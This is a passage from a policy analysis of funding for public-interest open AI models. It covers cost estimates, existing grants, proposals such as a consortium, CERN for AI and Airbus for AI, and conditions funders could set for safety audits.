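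| Staff | $10.5 million (35 people) | $75 million (150 people) | $1.5 billion (3,000 people) |
| Safety | $1.8 million | $22.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Inference | $1.1 million (64 chips) | $17.5 million (1,000 chips) | $1.8 billion (100,000 chips) |
| **Total** | **$33 million** | **$315 million** | **$26 billion** |

The computing budget for a research model is based on the 8.34 million GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, rounded up to 10 million to allow for preparing data, at $2 an hour. The $200 million for the best model of its size is between what two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent in about a year. The figure for a frontier model is the rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on research computing each year.

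Staff cost $300,000 each at the research institute and $500,000 each at the more ambitious developers, which would have to compete with companies to hire them. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a European laboratory, assumes 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each a year.

The safety budget for a research model covers two releases a year at the $878,000 estimated for a basic programme. The safety budget for the best model of its size covers 30 staff and $7.5 million for computing and outside specialists. The frontier budget sets aside about a tenth for safety, which is a judgement based on the developer's added need to guard its weights against theft. Inference costs are based on running the chips all year at $2 an hour.

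The research estimate is the most reliable because it is based mostly on Ai2's own records. The frontier estimate is much rougher, and it will soon be out of date if Anthropic keeps increasing its spending.

### How far existing money goes

The table converts three awards into yearly sums, at rough exchange rates of $1.25 to the Swiss franc and $0.72 to the Canadian dollar.

| Funding | Total | Period | Yearly value |
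|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | CHF 20 million, plus over 10 million GPU-hours | Four years (assumed) | $11 million |
| Ai2's project with the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million | Five years | $30 million |
| LawZero's award from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Five years (assumed) | Up to $43 million |

The Swiss government's CHF 20 million lasts until 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*. Even with the donated computing, this support is worth only a third of the estimated cost of a research model each year. The Swiss team probably manages on less because the universities already employ many of the people involved. Computing could be a tighter limit. The main run for Apertus 70B took 6 million GPU-hours, so version 2.0 may well need a new allocation.

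OpenEuroLLM also works at the scale of a research model. Training Prelude 9B took roughly 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much as the main phase of Olmo 3 32B. Training the planned 32-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what Apertus 70B took.

Ai2's award would nearly pay for a research model by itself, but Ai2 (2025) describes a broader project that also supports four universities and covers models for images as well as text. Some other gifts to Ai2 can't be spent on Olmo. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*, reports that in November Google gave the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. Adding up a nonprofit's grants can therefore overstate the funding for its language models.

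LawZero's award is the largest of the three, although LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" C$300 million. Riehl reports that it will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. If spent over three years, the award would provide up to $72 million a year. That could pay for a good deal of research and for adapting existing models as guardrails, but training a Scientist AI from scratch would cost far more if it had to keep up with the agents it checks.

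None of these developers can afford to compete to build the best model of a given size. Even combined, the three awards total about $84 million a year, roughly a quarter of the estimated cost.

### Who would pay for something larger

A developer that wanted more would need many funders or one very rich one. Juijn and colleagues want European governments to jointly fund a laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international company modelled on the European aircraft maker. Other proposals rely on businesses, donors or public buyers.

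| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company consortium | Perhaps 10 to 50 companies | The members | Companies stop paying and use the model anyway |
| Nvidia's Nemotron coalition | Mainly Nvidia | Nvidia, with its partners | Nvidia changes its plans |
| CERN for AI | The EU, member countries and private partners | A board of member countries | The budget is too small by the time it arrives |
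| Airbus for AI | Governments, and later customers | The company's managers | Governments favour their own firms |
| Publicly paid inference | Governments | Public bodies that choose the model and host | Few people use the service |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors and the developer's board | Donors lose interest |

### A consortium of companies

Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, expects companies to jointly fund open models. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he argues that few companies will be able to afford a good model of their own as training costs rise from millions of dollars to billions, but that many would still pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if enough others joined. In return, members might influence the model's size or get early access to build tools for it.

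A fiftieth of the yearly budget would be about $520 million at the frontier, more than most companies would spend on a model they don't control. If the goal were instead to build the best model of its size, that share would be $6.3 million. A bank or carmaker that relies on open models could afford that, so Lambert's idea looks much more practical below the frontier.

The main difficulty is that companies can use an open model without joining the consortium. If the model is worth $20 million a year to each of 50 companies and each pays $6.3 million, each is $13.7 million better off. But a company that leaves still gets the model and saves its fee, while the other 49 pay only slightly more. A company has a reason to stay only if early access and influence are worth more to it than the fee. The consortium could make early access more valuable by delaying the public release, but that would make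 the model less useful to everyone else.

Lambert says his instinct is to expect such a project to fail, because training a good model requires a focused team with its own vision, and a consortium has to please many users. He still considers a consortium inevitable, partly because he expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to have trouble paying for ever more expensive models. That prediction matters because most businesses have little reason to pay for another model while Chinese companies keep giving away strong ones.

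### Nvidia as the main funder

Nvidia avoids this difficulty because it profits when other people use open models on its chips. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, to train an open model on Nvidia's cloud service. Mistral and Nvidia are building the first base model, while the other members contribute data, tests and expertise, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. Public-interest developers could build on the coalition's models, though the coalition isn't a public-interest developer itself because its members are companies.

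Lambert gives several reasons why Nvidia might stop. Nemotron could become good enough to annoy Nvidia's largest customers, who sell models themselves. Those customers could also start making their own chips, which would leave Nvidia with less money to give away. Or Nvidia might decide to keep its best models private.

Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November, the Associated Press reported (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company while the board looks for a permanent successor. NVIDIA expects its operations and product plans to continue without interruption, and it has given no sign that it will cut its support for open models. But Huang had led the company since 1993, and a new chief executive may want to review what it gives away.

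Such a cut would affect several public-interest developers. Nvidia promised $77 million of the $152 million for Ai2's project. Without it, the project would have only the National Science Foundation's share of $15 million a year, less than half the cost of a research model. LawZero relies on Nvidia for some of its computing. Marin's latest chips came from the foundation of Huang and his wife, which is separate from the company, so the resignation wouldn't necessarily affect that support directly.

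### CERN for AI

Juijn and colleagues estimate that their laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years. They itemise it as follows:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips
- €5 billion for the equipment that connects them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment
- €4.5 billion for staff
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other running costs

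At $1.15 to the euro, this comes to about $12 billion a year, less than half the estimated cost of competing at the frontier. When Juijn and colleagues made the proposal in 2024, they thought this many chips would make the laboratory competitive by 2026. Anthropic is now on course to spend more on computing in one year than the laboratory would spend in total over three years. A government that approves a fixed budget for a frontier project should expect it to be small compared with competitors' spending by the time the machines are running.

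Juijn and colleagues suggest three to ten research programmes on neglected ways of making AI trustworthy, including better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, rather than trying to beat American companies at their own methods. That is a sensible job for a public laboratory, but it weakens the case for buying all the chips at once. They reply that any successful method will eventually need testing at a large scale, and that researchers won't join a laboratory without good computers. The laboratory could address both points by starting smaller and buying more chips as its methods succeed.

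*Building CERN for AI*, a later blueprint from the International Center for Future Generations, gives the laboratory's member countries ultimate control. One independent expert board would check that the work served the laboratory's mission, and another would advise on scaling up and deploying its systems. Programme directors could fund outside teams quickly, while permanent staff did the work that needed tighter security.

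The members might still insist on each hosting part of the laboratory. Juijn and colleagues want no more than five computing sites, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly. They point to a language project in which 16 countries share less than €100 million, too little in their view for a competitive general model. They are probably right, though a single team could build a good research model with that budget.

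### Airbus for AI

Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland combine their national projects in one company. The company would pretrain shared models, and an organisation in each country would adapt them to local languages and run them in local data centres. They suggest that the company start with four laboratories instead of twenty, and that its managers base decisions on customers' needs instead of political favour.

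One proposal puts the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, but advises against starting with one because good open models already exist. Its pilot would use 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000, and ten people for three months, who would cost another $750,000 at $300,000 a year each. A few governments could therefore try the idea for about $900,000 before committing billions.

The comparison with Airbus has limits, some of which the proposal acknowledges. Boeing's 747 programme cost perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion in today's money, but airliners stay on the market for decades. A frontier AI developer would have to spend at least that much every year. States could also guarantee demand for Airbus more easily because it had a few large customers, many of them close to governments, whereas hundreds of millions of people choose their own chatbot.

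The company might not be a public-interest developer either. Tan, Jackson and colleagues would let governments buy shares and let companies such as Mistral and Cohere take part, so it would probably owe investors a return. They consider this necessary because research consortia such as OpenEuroLLM tend to divide a fixed budget among many research agendas and produce models that few people use. Their criticism is fair if the goal is to compete with ChatGPT, but less so if the goal is a model for scientists.

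### Paying for use

Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue that governments should pay for inference, post-training and data as well as pretraining. A basic public service would be fairly cheap. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and is busy a third of the time, a thousand chips could give about 1.4 million people 20,000 tokens a day each. That would cost $17.5 million a year, or roughly $12 a person. Larger models would run more slowly, and the service would need staff, so the real cost could be several times higher.

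Public bodies already spend much more on software than on public AI. Switzerland will spend CHF 140 million on Microsoft licences over two years, about 14 times the yearly cash value of its grant to the AI initiative. Apertus can't replace a spreadsheet or an email system, but a government could redirect a small part of its software budget to running public models. A multi-year contract would give the developer or host a steadier income than a series of research grants. The government should pay at least partly for keeping the service available, since paying for every answer would encourage the host to maximize use.

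### What philanthropy can and can't do

Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, began in 2025 with $400 million from the French government, companies and philanthropies. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that it hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. If it raised that much and spent it evenly, it would have $500 million a year. That could pay for the best model of its size, but only if Current AI stopped supporting most other projects. Joshua Tan, who helped write both *Airbus for AI* and the argument for public inference, is affiliated with Current AI, so he has an interest in more spending of this kind.

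Donors could fund a research model permanently by giving the developer an endowment and letting it spend only the returns. At a 5% annual return, spending $33 million a year would require an endowment of about $670 million. Funding the best model of the same size would require $6.3 billion. An endowment would also protect the developer if a funder changed its mind, which matters more to a small institute than a slightly larger grant.

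The form of funding may affect what recipients do with it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) compared how 104,226 scientific papers were funded with which AI models they used. Public funding was associated with more use of open-weight models, and companies' cloud credits with less. Donated hardware and supercomputer time were associated with more open-weight use and more work that built on existing models. The study can't show that the funding caused these differences, because scientists who already wanted a closed model may have been more likely to ask for credits. It also covers people who use models rather than people who train them. Still, a donor who wants to support open research has some reason to give money or computing time instead of credits for one company's service.

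### Objections to public funding

Some critics think that public projects are too slow for AI. Tan, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge delays at the ITER fusion project and the Galileo satellite system, where governments repeatedly disagreed about money. They propose starting with a small team, setting milestones and agreeing in advance how to close the project if it misses them. The Swiss team released a new version of Apertus in about ten months, so a public project can move reasonably quickly when a few institutions control it. There is much less evidence that 15 governments could do the same with a multibillion-euro laboratory.

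Powerful interests could also capture the money. A minister may favour a company in a politically important constituency, or a foreign buyer may acquire a firm that taxpayers supported. The American chipmaker AMD bought the Finnish company Silo AI, which had used publicly funded supercomputers. Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose avoiding permanent national quotas and, if the company becomes a public utility, publishing its costs and rotating its regulators. Unless the model is too dangerous to publish, publishing it also helps, because a buyer who hires the team can't take back files that are already public.

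A harder objection is that regulation or buying access to existing models would be better value. If a subscription costs $240 a year, $315 million would buy 1.3 million people a year's access to a company's model, which would probably be better than anything the public developer could make. A government could also host someone else's open-weight model and pay only for inference and staff. Either option is a better way to give citizens a capable chatbot than training a new model.

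A subscription to a commercial model doesn't let scientists study the training data, and the company or a foreign government can end it. Scientists can keep using weights they have downloaded, but they usually still can't study the training data. Avoiding both problems justifies spending $33 million a year on a research model much more easily than $26 billion on a frontier one.

Regulation can require OpenAI to test its systems, which a public model can't do, so a government that could afford only one of the two should regulate the most capable models first. Juijn and colleagues argue that rules alone won't solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy. They are right, but researchers can do much of this work on models well below the frontier. Andy Konwinski, who supports a large research commons, even thinks having less money than the companies could push scientists towards methods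 the companies overlook.

### How funders could require safety work

Most laws on dangerous AI abilities don't cover models as small as Apertus, but a funder can set its own conditions, and it has the most influence before it signs the grant.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of a system, see its reasoning and the probabilities behind its answers, and can switch its safety filters on and off. A level 2 audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. The auditors get deeper access to the system, read internal documents such as unredacted safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough), interview staff in several departments, and do some continuous monitoring.

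A fully open developer eventually gives everyone most of the technical access that level 1 requires. The condition should therefore give auditors that access before release, while they can still prevent a mistake. It should also cover the developer's decisions, because outsiders can't tell from the weights whether anyone ignored a warning. Funders could adapt the conditions to the target:

| Condition | Research model | Best model of its size | Frontier model |
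|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Level 1 before each major release | Level 1 before each major release, and level 2 every year | At least level 2 before release |
| Minimum safety spending | 5% of the budget or $900,000 a release, whichever is more | 7% of the budget | 10% of the budget |
| Release review | The developer decides and publishes its reasons | Independent reviewers can delay release | Independent reviewers can keep the weights private |

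A level 1 audit by three people over two months would cost about $150,000 at the salary assumed for a research institute. A level 2 audit by six people over six months would cost $1.5 million at the higher salary. That is less than 0.5% of the yearly cost of the best model of its size, so price is a poor reason to leave audits out.

For small developers, a grant should set a minimum sum for safety work as well as a percentage. For the Swiss programme, 5% of $11 million would be about $560,000 a year, less than the estimated cost of a basic safety programme for one release. The grant should also list what counts as safety work, including the cost of specialists and native speakers. Otherwise, a developer could count ordinary testing. Unspent safety money should go back to the funder instead of into a longer training run.

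The payment schedule matters as much as the amount. If a funder holds back the last $2 million of a grant until the weights are public, the developer has a financial incentive to release a model that failed a safety test. The funder could instead make the final payment when the developer has finished the tests and reported the results, even if the developer then keeps the weights private. A funder also shouldn't promise the public a launch date before the review, since that would add pressure to release the model.

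Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditors. Tan, Jackson and colleagues suggest that a public AI utility could fund independent audits through a small charge on its revenue. A nonprofit that gives its models away has little revenue to charge, so its funders would have to pay for audits directly. Tan, Jackson and colleagues also suggest that regulators might tie new investment to open-weight releases or independent audits. Audits are the better condition, because a developer that must publish its weights to get more money can't easily withhold a dangerous model.

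A funder also needs penalties it would be willing to use. Cancelling a grant could close a small institute and end its safety work, so a developer may not believe the threat. Delaying the next allocation of chips until the developer fixes a problem would be more credible. If all of a developer's funders accepted the same audit, the developer would have less paperwork and couldn't escape a strict funder's conditions by moving the work to a grant from a more lenient one.
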